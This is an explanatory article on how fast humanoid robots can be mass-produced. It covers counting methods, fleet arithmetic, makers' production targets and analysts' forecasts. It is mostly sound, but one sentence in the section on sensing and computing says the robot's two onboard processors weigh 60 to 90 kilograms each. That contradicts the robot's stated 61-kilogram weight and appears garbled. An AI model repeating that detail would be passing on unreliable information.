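# Forecasts of how fast humanoid and general-purpose robots can be mass-produced

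## What counts as a general-purpose robot, and how output is counted

A general-purpose robot is a machine intended for many different physical tasks, which can move from one job to another with only a change of software. An older kind of robot, such as a welding arm on a car line, may do the same job for ten years. Most companies that now want to sell general-purpose robots have made them humanoid, or roughly human in shape, with a torso, two arms and usually two legs, because stairs, door handles and workbenches already suit human bodies. The two terms overlap only partly, because a general-purpose robot could have six legs or none, and many humanoids on sale today are used mainly for stage performances.

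In 2026, factories, nearly all of them Chinese, are making tens of thousands of humanoid robots. Makers, banks and researchers disagree by decades about how soon that number could reach many millions. They disagree partly about factories and parts, and partly because they count differently. People use "humanoid" for quite different machines, and "output" for anything from a production line's design target to a robot at work in a warehouse.

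### The parts of one robot

Figure 03, made by the American company Figure, is a reasonable example of a humanoid. Figure says it is 5 feet 8 inches (about 1.7 metres) tall, weighs 61 kilograms and can carry 20 kilograms. An actuator, which combines a motor, gearing, sensors and drive electronics, moves each joint. Engineers count joints in degrees of freedom, one for each independent direction of movement, so a shoulder that works like a human one has three. A humanoid's body has roughly 20 to 30 degrees of freedom, excluding the fingers. The robot directory Humanoid.Guide lists 30 for Figure 03 overall and 20 for its hands. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists 56 in total for a larger robot that is 1.9 metres tall and weighs 90 kilograms.

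Hands push the number up. A human hand has about 20 to 27 degrees of freedom, according to *Humanoid robots*, an overview by the consultancy McKinsey, and most robot hands have far fewer because many of their finger joints cannot move independently. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has about 10,000 parts, and the company's managers consider the hand its most difficult piece of hardware, according to 易 (2026) in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, an article for the Chinese news site Huxiu.

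Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* lists a capacity of 2.3 kilowatt-hours and a running time of five hours for the robot's torso battery, which implies an average draw of about 460 watts. Notebookcheck reported that the robot charges at 2 kilowatts through coils in its feet. At that rate a full charge would take a little over an hour, and a robot that alternated between work and charging could in principle run for about 19 hours a day. The five-hour running time is Figure's own number, and it is longer than the two to four hours McKinsey gives for most humanoids. Boston Dynamics quotes four hours for Atlas, or two when it lifts heavy loads, with a three-minute battery swap.

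The rest is sensing and computing. Figure 03 has cameras in its hands, as well as touch sensors that the company says can register a weight of three grams. Its control software runs on two low-power graphics processors inside the body. These two machines weigh 60 to 90 kilograms each and, by Figure's numbers, use about half a kilowatt while working, which gives a starting point for estimating how much metal and electricity a fleet would need.

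### Four kinds of machine in one total

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) has compiled robot statistics for three decades but only recently began to count humanoids. Under its questionnaire for makers, the *Humanoid Robot Survey*, a humanoid must have a human-like torso, arms, human-like perception and either legs or wheels to move on. The IFR asks makers to report machines above and below 140 centimetres separately. Few other counts are as explicit, and most published totals combine several kinds of robot with different uses, prices and parts.

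Most long-range forecasts concern full-size humanoids on two legs, such as Atlas, Figure 03 and Optimus, which are also what most people picture. Small humanoids sell in much larger numbers. In China, companies rent them for shows, and universities buy them for research. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) names two small models, Unitree's G1 and AgiBot's X series, as the main models for these uses. Unitree has sold humanoids for under 10,000 dollars, but McKinsey judges them better suited to demonstration and research than to industry because they can carry very little and have limited safety features.

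Wheeled two-armed robots have a humanoid upper body on a rolling base. The Chinese company Galbot sells one, the S1, for heavy loads in factories and warehouses. These robots need no leg actuators and cannot fall over as a biped can, so a factory able to make 10,000 of them a year could not necessarily make 10,000 walking robots. The market researcher IDC (2026) puts wheeled humanoids and full-size bipeds in separate categories, but many others group them together. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026) describes a range of full-size, smaller and wheeled robots, all of which count toward AgiBot's lead in world shipments.

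Pre-programmed entertainment robots differ from other models more in software than in body. A robot that performs a fixed dance routine may have the same legs as one that a laboratory is teaching to sort parcels, but it is not general-purpose in any useful sense. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors on a call that the impressive demonstrations online "are pre-programmed or remote controlled" and that no humanoid can yet do generalized tasks, according to AllMind's transcript. Musk was promoting Optimus as the first that will, so he is not a neutral source. Still, Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, research and the production of training data together accounted for more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026.

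A company's total can change more than tenfold depending on which robots are counted. The research firm Omdia credited the Shenzhen maker UBTech with 1,000 humanoids for 2025, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). The consultancy Frost & Sullivan credited it with nearly 13,840 for the same year, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Firms Dominate Global Humanoid Robot Revenue Ranking, Frost & Sullivan Says* (2026). Frost & Sullivan put UBTech's revenue from those robots at 130 million dollars, or about 9,400 dollars each. For robots that buyers put to production work, it counted 700 units worldwide and 47 million dollars in revenue, or about 67,000 dollars each. Most of the robots in UBTech's larger total were therefore probably small, cheap models of a kind that Omdia left out.

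World totals diverge for similar reasons. Omdia put the 2025 total at about 13,000 humanoids, while the IFR put it at about 7,000. The IFR counted only full-size machines, above 140 centimetres, for commercial and professional use beyond research and entertainment, so the two figures don't conflict (LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). Counts for the first half of 2026 range from 19,100, cited in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), to more than 40,000 from China alone, which Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) attributes to an industry committee. A growth rate is meaningless if its first year comes from one of these series and its second from another.

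### Capacity, output, shipments and orders

People who agree on which robots to count may still count them at different stages, from the design of the factory to the day a robot starts work.

| Quantity | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Nameplate capacity | The yearly output that engineers designed a factory or line to reach, whether or not it ever has |
| Current rate | Robots finished in a recent week or month, which companies often multiply up to a year |
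| Units built | All finished robots, including those the maker keeps |
| Shipments | Robots that have left the maker for a customer |
| Booked sales | Robots whose price the maker has entered in its accounts as revenue |
| Binding orders | Robots that a customer has a contractual duty to buy |
| Framework agreements | Terms, often with a headline volume, under which a customer may place orders later |
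| Pre-orders | Reservations, usually with a small deposit that the buyer can get back |
| Robots in use | Machines at work today, which make up the fleet |

Tesla's accounts show how far apart the top rows can be. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists the capacity of each car line, warns that "Installed capacity ≠ current production rate", and names equipment uptime, component supply and factory upgrades among the causes of the difference. The lines for Tesla's two mass-market cars, the Model 3 and Model Y, had a combined capacity of more than 2.1 million a year, and output that quarter ran at about 83 percent of it. The Cybertruck pickup line had a capacity of more than 125,000 a year. Tesla built 8,822 vehicles of all its other models combined that quarter, so even if all of them were Cybertrucks, that line ran at no more than about 28 percent of capacity. Tesla has been building cars for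 many years, and weak demand can idle a line just as a parts shortage can.

Optimus so far has only a design figure for output. Its first line, in Fremont, California, has a nameplate capacity of one million robots a year. In October 2026 Tesla announced that production had begun, but left the robot's capacity entry blank and disclosed neither output nor orders, as 易 reported. Musk's target of 20,000 robots a week, which he said was at least a year away, is about the same rate, at 1.04 million a year. If weekly output rose evenly from zero to 20,000 over twelve months, Tesla would build about 520,000 robots that year, not a million. Musk expects a slower start, with a long flat stretch before output climbs.

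The number of robots a company builds can also differ from the number it ships. Unitree reported that in 2025 it built more than 6,500 humanoids and shipped more than 5,500 to end customers, with a higher number on order. It left its wheeled two-armed robots out of these figures and advised against adding different types together. Omdia had estimated Unitree's shipments for the year at 4,200, so outside estimates can be too low as well as too high. At an established manufacturer, the gap between production and shipments depends on changes in inventory. In the third quarter of 2026, Tesla (2026) built 464,391 vehicles and delivered 486,532, taking the difference from inventory. A young robot maker may also keep much of what it builds. Tesla plans to put its first 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots into an in-house training programme, so they will count as output and perhaps as part of the working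 fleet, but not as shipments. Musk does not expect to deliver any Optimus robots to other companies before about the end of 2027.

Company accounts are a more reliable check than press releases because auditors and securities regulators review them. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) summarises the prospectus for Unitree's stock-market listing, which reports total sales of 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025. That total is consistent with the company's own claim for 2025 if it sold very few humanoids in the previous two years, or if some late shipments had not yet been recorded as sales. Rental complicates this check. A company that offers robots as a service keeps ownership of them and collects a monthly fee, so it can ship a thousand robots and record very little revenue at first.

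Orders are weaker evidence of output than any of these. A binding order commits the buyer's money but does not prove that the maker can deliver. A framework agreement for 10,000 robots may not commit the buyer to purchasing any, and a pre-order mostly indicates interest.

The narrowest count includes only robots that do useful work. The IFR asks makers to report installations, meaning a robot has started productive work at a customer's site, and accepts shipments only where that is impossible. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters (2026), in *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work. Their buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for training AI models. Car makers, among the keenest early customers, had single- or double-digit numbers of humanoids in a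 plant.

### From yearly output to a fleet

Forecasts for 2050 usually concern the fleet, the number of robots working at one time, while factories produce a yearly flow. A simple sum connects the two:

next year's fleet = this year's fleet + output − retirements

Suppose that factories make the same number of robots every year and that each robot lasts exactly five years. For five years the fleet grows by the whole of each year's output. Then the first batch wears out, retirements equal output, and growth stops, with the fleet holding the last five years' production. In general:

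steady fleet = yearly output × service life

A production line that made a million robots a year, each lasting five years, could sustain a fleet of at most five million. Maintaining a fleet of 300 million robots with the same lifespan would take 60 million new ones a year. The world's motor industry builds about 90 million vehicles a year, so replacement alone would require an industry two-thirds as large by number of machines, though a robot weighs far less than a car. The need would fall to 30 million a year if the robots lasted ten years and rise to 100 million if they lasted three. No one has yet run humanoids in large numbers for long enough to know how long they last, and Musk lists service life among the problems that Optimus still has to overcome.

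Industrial robots, the fixed arms used in car and electronics plants, show how installations and retirements determine a fleet's growth. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports a working stock of 5 million at the end of 2025, up 9 percent in a year, and more than 600,000 new installations. The stock therefore rose by about 410,000, so roughly 190,000 robots must have retired. That is only about 4 percent of the fleet, because the robots now wearing out were bought when factories installed far fewer each year. A fast-growing humanoid fleet would also have few retirements at first, since almost all its robots would be young, and nearly every new robot would add to the total. One service life later, the robots built during the boom would need replacing in similarly large numbers.

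Forecasts of annual shipments in 2030 differ widely. Smart Analytics Global expects 500,000 humanoids, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), and Bank of America expects 1.2 million. Tesla is building a second site in Texas with a long-term target of 10 million a year. In a survey by the consultancy Bain, projections of the market's value in 2035 range from $38 billion to more than $200 billion.

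Such numbers reflect five views. Robot makers talk of producing millions a year by about 2030. Bank and consultancy analysts mostly expect slow growth until 2035 and a very large fleet by 2050 or 2060. The conversion view is that car factories could switch to making robots within a few years if governments or investors wanted it badly enough. The self-expansion view is that robots will build more robots and the factories to make them, making growth self-reinforcing. Sceptics expect that the robots produced in large numbers will not be humanoid.

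## The makers' view: millions of robots a year by about 2030

Most of the talk of millions of robots a year comes from two car companies, Tesla and China's XPeng. In November 2025, XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, said the company aimed to sell more than one million humanoids a year by 2030 (Huang, *Xpeng’s Third-Quarter Loss Shrinks 79%*, 2025). Tesla designed its first Optimus production line for the same annual output. Most other makers that have set dates are aiming for thousands or tens of thousands.

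Elon Musk goes much further, though his largest numbers are for the world's robot fleet, not Tesla's output. In a Forbes interview on 18 May 2026, he forecast at least 100 million humanoids worldwide in five years, and perhaps one billion. On 1 September, at a G20 ministerial meeting on innovation, he forecast one billion in ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026). Later that month he told Chinese state television there would be at least one billion within ten years, and perhaps 10 billion in 15 and 100 billion in 20, according to 每日经济新闻's *马斯克预测未来世界* (2026).

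Even 100 million robots by 2031 is more than the makers' own plans would produce. If, starting tomorrow, XPeng and Tesla's first production line each made a million robots a year and Tesla's planned Texas site made its long-term target of 10 million a year, they would build 60 million in five years.

### The case for fast growth

XPeng CEO He Xiaopeng's argument starts with what a carmaker already has. In KrASIA's interview *Xpeng's next chapter lies in physical AI, says CEO He Xiaopeng*, he said that cars and robots share perception systems, central computers and about 70 percent of the AI software. Nearly 10,000 people from XPeng's car division support work on its humanoid, IRON, and this year's research spending on robots is close to 3 billion yuan (about 450 million dollars), according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026). A start-up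 would need years to hire that many people. But he also conceded that cars contain nothing like a robot's synthetic skin or its joints, which give IRON 76 degrees of freedom.

AgiBot makes no cars but gets some of the same advantage from its suppliers. Its supply-chain chief, Zhan Kun, said in China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) that about 60 percent of the suppliers it added last year were listed companies or firms from the car industry's supply chain. AgiBot took more than two years to make its first 5,000 robots and six months to make the next 10,000. Zhan credits the speedup largely to the new suppliers' experience of large-scale manufacturing.

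Makers also expect prices to fall as volumes rise. Figure's *BotQ*, an account of the company's factory of that name, describes one way this happens. Figure's previous robot used parts that computer-controlled machines cut slowly from solid metal. For Figure 03, the company switched to moulding, casting and stamping, and parts that used to take more than a week now take under 20 seconds. The steel moulds are expensive, so the switch saves money only if Figure builds enough robots to spread their cost. Figure 03's components cost 90 percent less than its predecessor's, according to John Koetsier's *This Humanoid Robot Maker Is Doubling Deliveries Every Month*.

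A robot can also become more useful after purchase. XPeng plans to add abilities through software updates, charge for them by subscription and usage, and open a store where outside developers can sell skills. The company said at its AI day that one-off hardware sales would not sustain growth. Figure already updates its whole fleet at once and trains its control software on data from working robots, so in principle each robot it builds helps improve the others.

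Other buyers cannot find or keep workers. Yao Maoqing, a senior vice-president at AgiBot, says robots solve problems such as hard recruitment and high staff turnover. In June 2026 eight AgiBot robots worked around the clock for six days on a tablet production line in Nanchang, loading and moving parts to within a millimetre. The first workstation took about four months to set up, and later ones took one to two weeks. If setup times fall as much at other factories, installation should not limit sales for long.

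The makers' own executives see limits, however. Zhan said the main bottleneck was finding profitable uses, ahead of manufacturing capacity, and that chip supply was another. He thinks the world market for advanced robots may be only tens of thousands of units today, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *XPeng's IRON humanoid gets a job as a store assistant* (2026). IRON will cost more than 300,000 yuan (about 45,000 dollars), near the top of XPeng's car range, and He Xiaopeng expects a profit margin of around 50 percent. About 98 percent of planned production will go to commercial partners. Selling mainly to them is a sensible way to launch an expensive machine, but selling a million a year would probably require a much lower price, which the expected margin leaves room for.

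### Stated targets and their status

The table lists targets that makers have given in announcements, interviews and briefings to investors. It leaves out Tesla's.

| Maker | Target | Stated | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPeng | Start mass production | November 2025 | End of 2026 | Moved to January 2027 |
| XPeng | Build more than 1,000 a month | July 2026 | End of 2026 | Will miss on its own new schedule |
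| XPeng | Sell tens of thousands | November 2026 | 2027 | Not due |
| XPeng | Sell more than 1 million a year | November 2025 | 2030 | Not due |
| UBTech | Deliver 500 full-size humanoids | November 2025 | End of 2025 | Met: 1,079 |
| UBTech | Ship 5,000 Walker S | By August 2026 | End of 2026 | 921 full-size robots of all kinds sold in first half |
| UBTech | Capacity of 10,000 a year | March 2026 | End of 2026 | Over 6,000 at the end of 2025 |
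| UBTech and C&D | Sell at least 10,000 | October 2026 | 2030 | Not due |
| AgiBot | Ship 40,000 to 50,000 | July 2026 | End of 2026 | 9,700 in first half |
| Unitree | Ship 10,000 to 20,000 | February 2026 | End of 2026 | More than 7,000 in first half |
| Figure | First line able to build 12,000 a year | March 2025 | No date | 1,000th Figure 03 in July 2026 |
| 1X | Up to 10,000 for companies owned by the investor EQT | December 2025 | 2030 | Not due |
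| Hyundai and Boston Dynamics | Capacity of 30,000 a year | January 2026 | 2028 | Not due |
| Agility | Factory able to build 10,000 a year | September 2023 | No date | Under 650 shipped in first half |

Apptronik, a Texas company, announced in 2025 that the contract manufacturer Jabil would build its Apollo robot, but it gave no yearly production figure.

Reports of XPeng's largest target differ. Huang's article gives it as more than a million robots a year by 2030, while Ren (2026), in *Race against Tesla*, gives it as a million sold by then, which could mean a running total. XPeng's co-president, Brian Gu, hopes to sell tens of thousands in 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *Chinese carmaker Xpeng to begin mass production of humanoid robot in 2027*. If the figure is 30,000, sales would have to multiply by about 3.2 each year to reach a million in 2030 alone, or by about 2.8 to reach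 a running total of a million. The two targets require similar growth because, at these rates, most of the running total would come from the last year.

### The targets that have fallen due

UBTech has the best record. Late in 2025 it aimed to deliver 500 robots that year and then reach a capacity of 5,000 a year, according to AAP's *UBTECH Humanoid Robot Walker S2 Begins Mass Production and Delivery*. It delivered 1,079, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *UBTECH Robotics leads global market* (2026), and UBTech put its annualized capacity at over 6,000 by the end of the year. Sales have not kept up with capacity. UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026), which is about 31 percent of what that capacity could produce in six months.

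The company has nevertheless raised its 2026 guidance for the Walker S, its industrial series, from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000, according to Counterpoint Research. Even if all 921 full-size robots sold in the first half were Walker S models, UBTech would need more than four times as many in the second half to reach 5,000. Its sales rose even more sharply during 2025. First-half sales this year were up 1,946.7 percent, according to 中华网's *优必选中期营收12.7亿，全尺寸人形机器人收入暴增1445%，蝉联全球第一* (2026), so UBTech must have sold about 45 full-size robots in the first half of 2025 and more than 1,000 in the second. As in 2025, it expects several product lines to begin deliveries late in the year.

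Its joint venture with C&D, a supply-chain and property company, has an easier target. Global Times' *Chinese robot upstart sets goal of selling at least 10,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the venture aims to sell at least 10,000 by 2030, or roughly 2,500 a year.

AgiBot has reached real production milestones, but it made no earlier promise to compare them with. The company finished its 10,000th robot in March 2026, according to AAP's *AGIBOT Declares 2026 "Deployment Year One" at APC 2026*, and its 15,000th in June. It therefore built about 10,000 in the first half of the year, which fits Counterpoint Research's count of 9,700 shipments. To meet its 2026 forecast, AgiBot would have to ship at least 30,000 more by the end of December. Counterpoint Research projects a little over 50,000 worldwide, so either AgiBot will fall well short or the two companies are counting different machines.

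Unitree is on course for the lower half of its range. 香港中通社's *宇樹科技發布科創板上市公告書* (2026) reports that Unitree's revenue grew by 48.5 percent in the first half of the year, and that the company attributed the slowdown from earlier years to a larger base, cooling excitement about the industry and stiffer competition.

XPeng's date for mass production has slipped only slightly. In November 2025 it first promised mass production by the end of 2026, as Monika reported in *XPENG unveils next-generation humanoid robot IRON*. XPeng (2026) repeated that date in September, when it opened its production lines, but the company has since moved it to January 2027. The missed monthly rate is more informative, because assembly speed is evidently not what limits IRON's output. Kitson reports that XPeng has built a line that can assemble a robot every 150 seconds, or 24 an hour. At that pace, one line could build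 1,000 robots in about 42 hours, and five lines running without a break could build a million a year.

Figure has demonstrated a high production rate, which is weaker evidence than sustained output. By late April 2026 it had delivered over 350 of its third-generation robots and shown that it could finish one an hour, up from one a day less than 120 days earlier. More than 80 percent passed their final tests on the first attempt. Its chief executive announced the 1,000th robot on 23 July, according to AlgeriaTech. Figure therefore added roughly 650 robots in 85 days, or just under eight a day, which is about what a line finishing one an hour would build in an eight-hour shift. At that pace it would build about 2,800 robots a year, less than a quarter of the 12,000 the line was designed to produce.

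Of the makers' plans, Agility's has had the longest time to be tested. In 2023 the Oregon company, which makes the warehouse robot Digit, announced RoboFab, a factory that could eventually build more than 10,000 Digits a year. Agility is not among Counterpoint Research's five largest makers, and the fifth, Leju, shipped 650 robots in the first half of 2026, so Agility shipped fewer. Agility set no date for reaching the full rate, so it has not strictly missed a target, but having a factory building has not been enough to bring it close to that rate.

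### Why makers announce large numbers

Raising money is the most obvious reason. In August 2026 XPeng's robotics division raised more than 900 million dollars at a valuation of over 6.3 billion, partly to speed up mass production, according to XPeng's *More than $900 million raised* (2026). It had no humanoid on the market, so investors had to judge it mainly on future volume. Such judgements depend on what companies say about themselves, which can mislead. Fortune (2025) found that Figure's work at a BMW plant was far more modest than the company's videos and its chief executive's comments had implied.

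Suppliers also need a forecast, because a supplier that takes on a new joint or sensor has to decide how much equipment to buy. It will not tool up for 100,000 sets if the customer is forecasting 2,000. *小鹏集团三季度净亏8.7亿元，机器人明年将进门店试用* (孙, 2026) reports that XPeng signed agreements with its chosen parts suppliers in September. Figure found no established supply chain for humanoids and had to design almost every part itself. It picked outside partners that could grow with it, and says they could supply 100,000 robots within four years.

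Subsidies probably matter too, though their influence is harder to trace. The city's website, Shenzhen Government Online, publicises UBTech's results and, in *UBTECH, Siemens forge strategic partnership to scale robot production* (2026), the company's agreement with Siemens to raise capacity to 10,000 robots. A city that wants a new industry has some reason to favour the company with the biggest plans when it hands out land, credit or grants.

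The makers may still believe their targets. If a robot is cheap only when moulds and automated lines make its parts, a company has to plan for high volume before it has the orders, and a cautious plan would keep the price high. Recent fast growth may also lead makers to expect more of it. XPeng's car deliveries rose 190 percent in the first ten months of 2025 and passed the year's goal early, and AgiBot's cumulative output tripled in six months.

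He is also more open about IRON's faults than someone only selling a story would probably be. He has said that its hands are at an early stage, that it cannot work in the rain and that it "certainly won't be a perfect employee". He calls himself "extremely optimistic in the long term and cautious in the short term". XPeng is still losing money, 870 million yuan in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so its research budget is a costly bet. On the call about those results, 孙 reports, He Xiaopeng said that the business model still needed work and that the challenge of the next two years was making robots safe, well built and useful across many real settings. If that takes the full two years, XPeng will have about two more to reach a million.

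## The analysts' view: slow growth to 2035 and a very large fleet by 2050 or 2060

Banks and consultancies mostly expect humanoids to spread slowly until the mid-2030s and very quickly after that. Morgan Stanley forecasts about one billion in use by 2050. Bank of America expects three billion by 2060, twice the number of cars in the world today, as Lichtenberg reported in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (2026).

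Unlike makers, who work out how many robots a factory could build, analysts forecast demand. They start from the labour market and estimate how many robots employers and households might want, and they spend much less time on who would build them.

### From jobs to robots

The investment bank William Blair explains the first steps clearly in *Race to Infinite Labor* (Sparenblek, Dorsheimer and colleagues, 2026). The report takes the number of workers and the average wage in each occupation from US government statistics, then ranks the occupations on five criteria: repetition, physicality, environment, dexterity and dependence on people. It ranks warehouse work, assembly, cleaning and food preparation as the most exposed to humanoids and management and teaching as the least, and then adds up the wages.

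They found that US jobs with meaningful physical exposure pay 1.3 to 1.7 trillion dollars a year in wages, and they put the "medium-term opportunity" at 3.8 to 5.4 trillion. The larger range is the total pay of about 61 to 66 million people in warehousing, manufacturing, construction, retail and hospitality, and healthcare, so it presumably includes surgeons and accountants. It is an upper limit on the work available in those sectors, not an estimate of how many robots customers will buy.

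To get from wages to a number of robots, an analyst also needs the share of jobs that robots take, the speed at which they take them, and a price. Goldman Sachs published its assumptions about the share in *Humanoid Robot* (Du and Isayama, 2024), which covers car manufacturing and four kinds of dangerous work, including coal mining and nuclear maintenance. Du and Isayama calculated that the world would need 1.1 to 3.5 million robots if robots took 5 to 15 percent of those jobs. At one robot per job, that implies a pool of roughly 22 or 23 million jobs.

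Du and Isayama compared the falling cost of a robot with the value of its work, assuming that it is twice as efficient as a person. They estimated that the cost would fall below the value between 2024 and 2027 for factories and between 2028 and 2031 for consumers. From all this they forecast shipments of 1.4 million robots in 2035. They assumed that a robot lasts five years, so steady sales at that rate would eventually support a fleet of seven million, twice the top of their range. Sales could stay that high for long only if robots also found work outside those five fields.

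### Morgan Stanley's billion robots

Morgan Stanley's first forecast covered the United States. Its analysts examined 831 job classes and 40 sectors, and *Almost Human* (Jonas, 2024) projected 40,000 humanoids by 2030, 8 million by 2040 and 63 million by 2050. Manufacturing, warehousing and food preparation would be among the first to adopt them, with more of healthcare, recreation and transport following in the 2030s.

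Morgan Stanley's *Could AI Robots Help Fill the Labor Gap?* adds that the 63 million robots could affect 40 percent of employees and about 3 trillion dollars of payroll. If 63 million is 40 percent of employees, the total is about 158 million employees, close to the number of people with jobs in the United States. The payroll comes to about 48,000 dollars per robot, a typical annual wage. The analysts therefore seem to have counted one robot for each affected worker. If each robot worked two shifts a day at human speed, half as many could do the same work.

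Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) extends the bank's forecast to the whole world, with about 930 million humanoids in workplaces and 80 million in homes by 2050. China would have 302.3 million. The United States would have 77.7 million, up from 63 million in the earlier forecast. Household robots, which make up 15 million of the new US total, account for nearly all of that increase. Ownership would range from 3 percent of households earning 50,000 to 75,000 dollars a year to 33 percent of those earning more than 200,000.

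The fleet figures below are Morgan Stanley's, as reported in *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025) and Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley* (2025).

| Year | Humanoids in use worldwide | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 13 million | |
| 2036 | 23.7 million | 82% |
| 2040 | 134 million | 54% |
| 2050 | About 1.02 billion | 22% |

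The forecast growth before 2035 is slow in absolute numbers but fast in percentage terms. Omdia's count for 2025 and Counterpoint Research's projection for 2026 add up to about 65,000 robots. To reach 13 million in 2035, that fleet would have to grow by about 80 percent a year for nine years. Adam Jonas, who led the work, thinks a useful household humanoid needs about another decade of progress in hardware and AI, followed by lower prices and acceptance by regulators and the public.

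Morgan Stanley assumed that a humanoid in a rich country cost about 200,000 dollars in 2024 and would cost 50,000 by 2050. Elsewhere the price would fall from about 50,000 to 15,000. Rich countries would have about 296 million of the robots in 2050, so the average price across the fleet would be about 25,000 dollars. Jonas and Zhong (2025) explain in *The Rise of the Humanoid Economy* that the bank's widely quoted 5 trillion dollars, more exactly 4.7 trillion, is the value of robots sold in 2050, not of the whole fleet. At 25,000 dollars each, that would be nearly 190 million robots sold that year, about twice the number of vehicles that the motor industry builds annually today.

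### The main projections

Newer forecasts cover different places and quantities. JPMorgan's November 2026 forecast covers only US production, according to Gunn's *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says* (2026). Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) forecasts world output in baseline and optimistic scenarios. Springer Professional describes a Commerzbank study, and a headline in Wallstreetcn's *行业跨入“早期商业化”阶段* (2026) mentions a new Deutsche Bank shipment forecast.

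| Forecaster | Stated | Projection | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 2026 | 500,000 in 2030 | Yearly shipments |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | 1.2 million in 2030 | Yearly shipments |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | 3 billion in 2060 | Fleet |
| Morgan Stanley | June 2026 | 446,000 in 2030, China only | Yearly shipments |
| Morgan Stanley | April 2025 | 13 million in 2035, 1 billion in 2050 | Fleet |
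| Morgan Stanley | May 2026 | $7.5 trillion in 2050 | Yearly revenue |
| JPMorgan | November 2026 | 300,000–400,000 in 2030, 1.5 million in 2035, US only | Yearly output |
| Goldman Sachs | January 2024 | 1.4 million in 2035 | Yearly shipments |
| Goldman Sachs | January 2024 | $38 billion in 2035 | Yearly revenue |
| Omdia | 2026 | 2.6 million in 2035 | Yearly shipments |
| Roland Berger | 2026 | 1–3 million in 2030, 10–30 million in 2035, 100–200 million in 2050 | Yearly output |
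| Roland Berger | 2026 | $300–750 billion in 2035, $2–4 trillion in 2050 | Yearly revenue |
| Commerzbank | June 2025 | 10 million in 2030, 1 billion in 2050 | Fleet |
| Deutsche Bank | June 2026 | 7 million in 2050 | Yearly shipments |

The forecasts for 2030 are fairly close. Morgan Stanley's number for China and JPMorgan's for the United States add up to about 800,000, which is between the forecasts from Smart Analytics Global and Bank of America. The forecasts for 2035 differ much more. Roland Berger's optimistic forecast of output is more than 20 times Goldman's, and JPMorgan expects the United States alone to build more robots than Goldman expected the whole world to ship. Goldman's forecast is nearly three years old, which explains some of the gap. The difference in method probably explains more, since Roland Berger modelled unit costs and demand and then drew on how fast supply chains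 had grown in other industries.

Deutsche Bank's forecast for 2050 is the outlier, at seven million robots a year. If each robot lasted five years, that rate would maintain a fleet of 35 million, or 3.5% of the one billion that Morgan Stanley forecasts.

The two largest fleet forecasts, from Bank of America and Morgan Stanley, are similar for robots at work. Bank of America expects three billion robots in 2060, with 62 percent in homes and about 1.1 billion at work. Morgan Stanley expects 930 million at work in 2050. The forecasts differ almost entirely in the number of household robots, for which neither bank has much evidence.

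Commerzbank's billion probably shouldn't count as a separate estimate. Morgan Stanley had published the same fleet size a few weeks earlier, with the same market of over 5 trillion dollars and the same comparison to the 20 largest carmakers, whose revenue is less than half that. The ten million for 2030 is harder to explain, since Bank of America's shipments would add up to only about 2.4 million if they grew at a steady rate from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030.

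JPMorgan's forecast that US output will reach 300,000 to 400,000 humanoid robots by 2030 depends heavily on Tesla. Most other American makers are aiming for only 10,000 to 30,000 a year, according to TMTPost's *摩根大通：到2030年美国人形机器人产量将达30万至40万台*. Even if five of them reached 30,000, Tesla would have to build the remaining 150,000 to 250,000. JPMorgan also expects a components market of 30 billion dollars in 2035, according to Automotive Business's *EUA podem produzir 400 mil robôs humanoides até 2030* (2026).

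Morgan Stanley also expects humanoids to be a minority of robots. The bank forecasts that sales of all robot hardware will reach 25 trillion dollars in 2050, according to Longport, several times its figure for humanoids.

### How the forecasts moved

In January 2026 Morgan Stanley expected Chinese makers to ship 14,000 humanoids during the year. It later doubled the forecast to 28,000, then raised it to 50,000 in June, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). The forecast covers only sales to outside customers, not prototypes, trial units or robots that makers keep. In December 2025 the bank's analysts had called the sector overhyped in the short term, partly because makers would not fill many of their orders that year and some orders were only framework agreements.

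The analysts attributed the June increase to commercial trials, government support and encouraging news from suppliers. The details are less impressive as a forecast for general-purpose robots. Wallstreetcn reported that half-size models such as Unitree's G1 would make up about 70 percent of the 50,000, mainly for entertainment, data collection, government projects and interactive commercial services. One prominent order, from the electricity company State Grid, is worth 6.8 billion yuan (about 940 million dollars) and covers 500 humanoids, 3,000 two-armed robots and 5,000 four-legged ones.

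*China's robot rush* (Chen, 2026) listed XPeng among the companies that were speeding up mass production, but XPeng has since delayed its start. Supplier expansion is also problematic evidence, because a gear maker may add machines in response to banks' forecasts, and the banks then have a reason to raise those forecasts.

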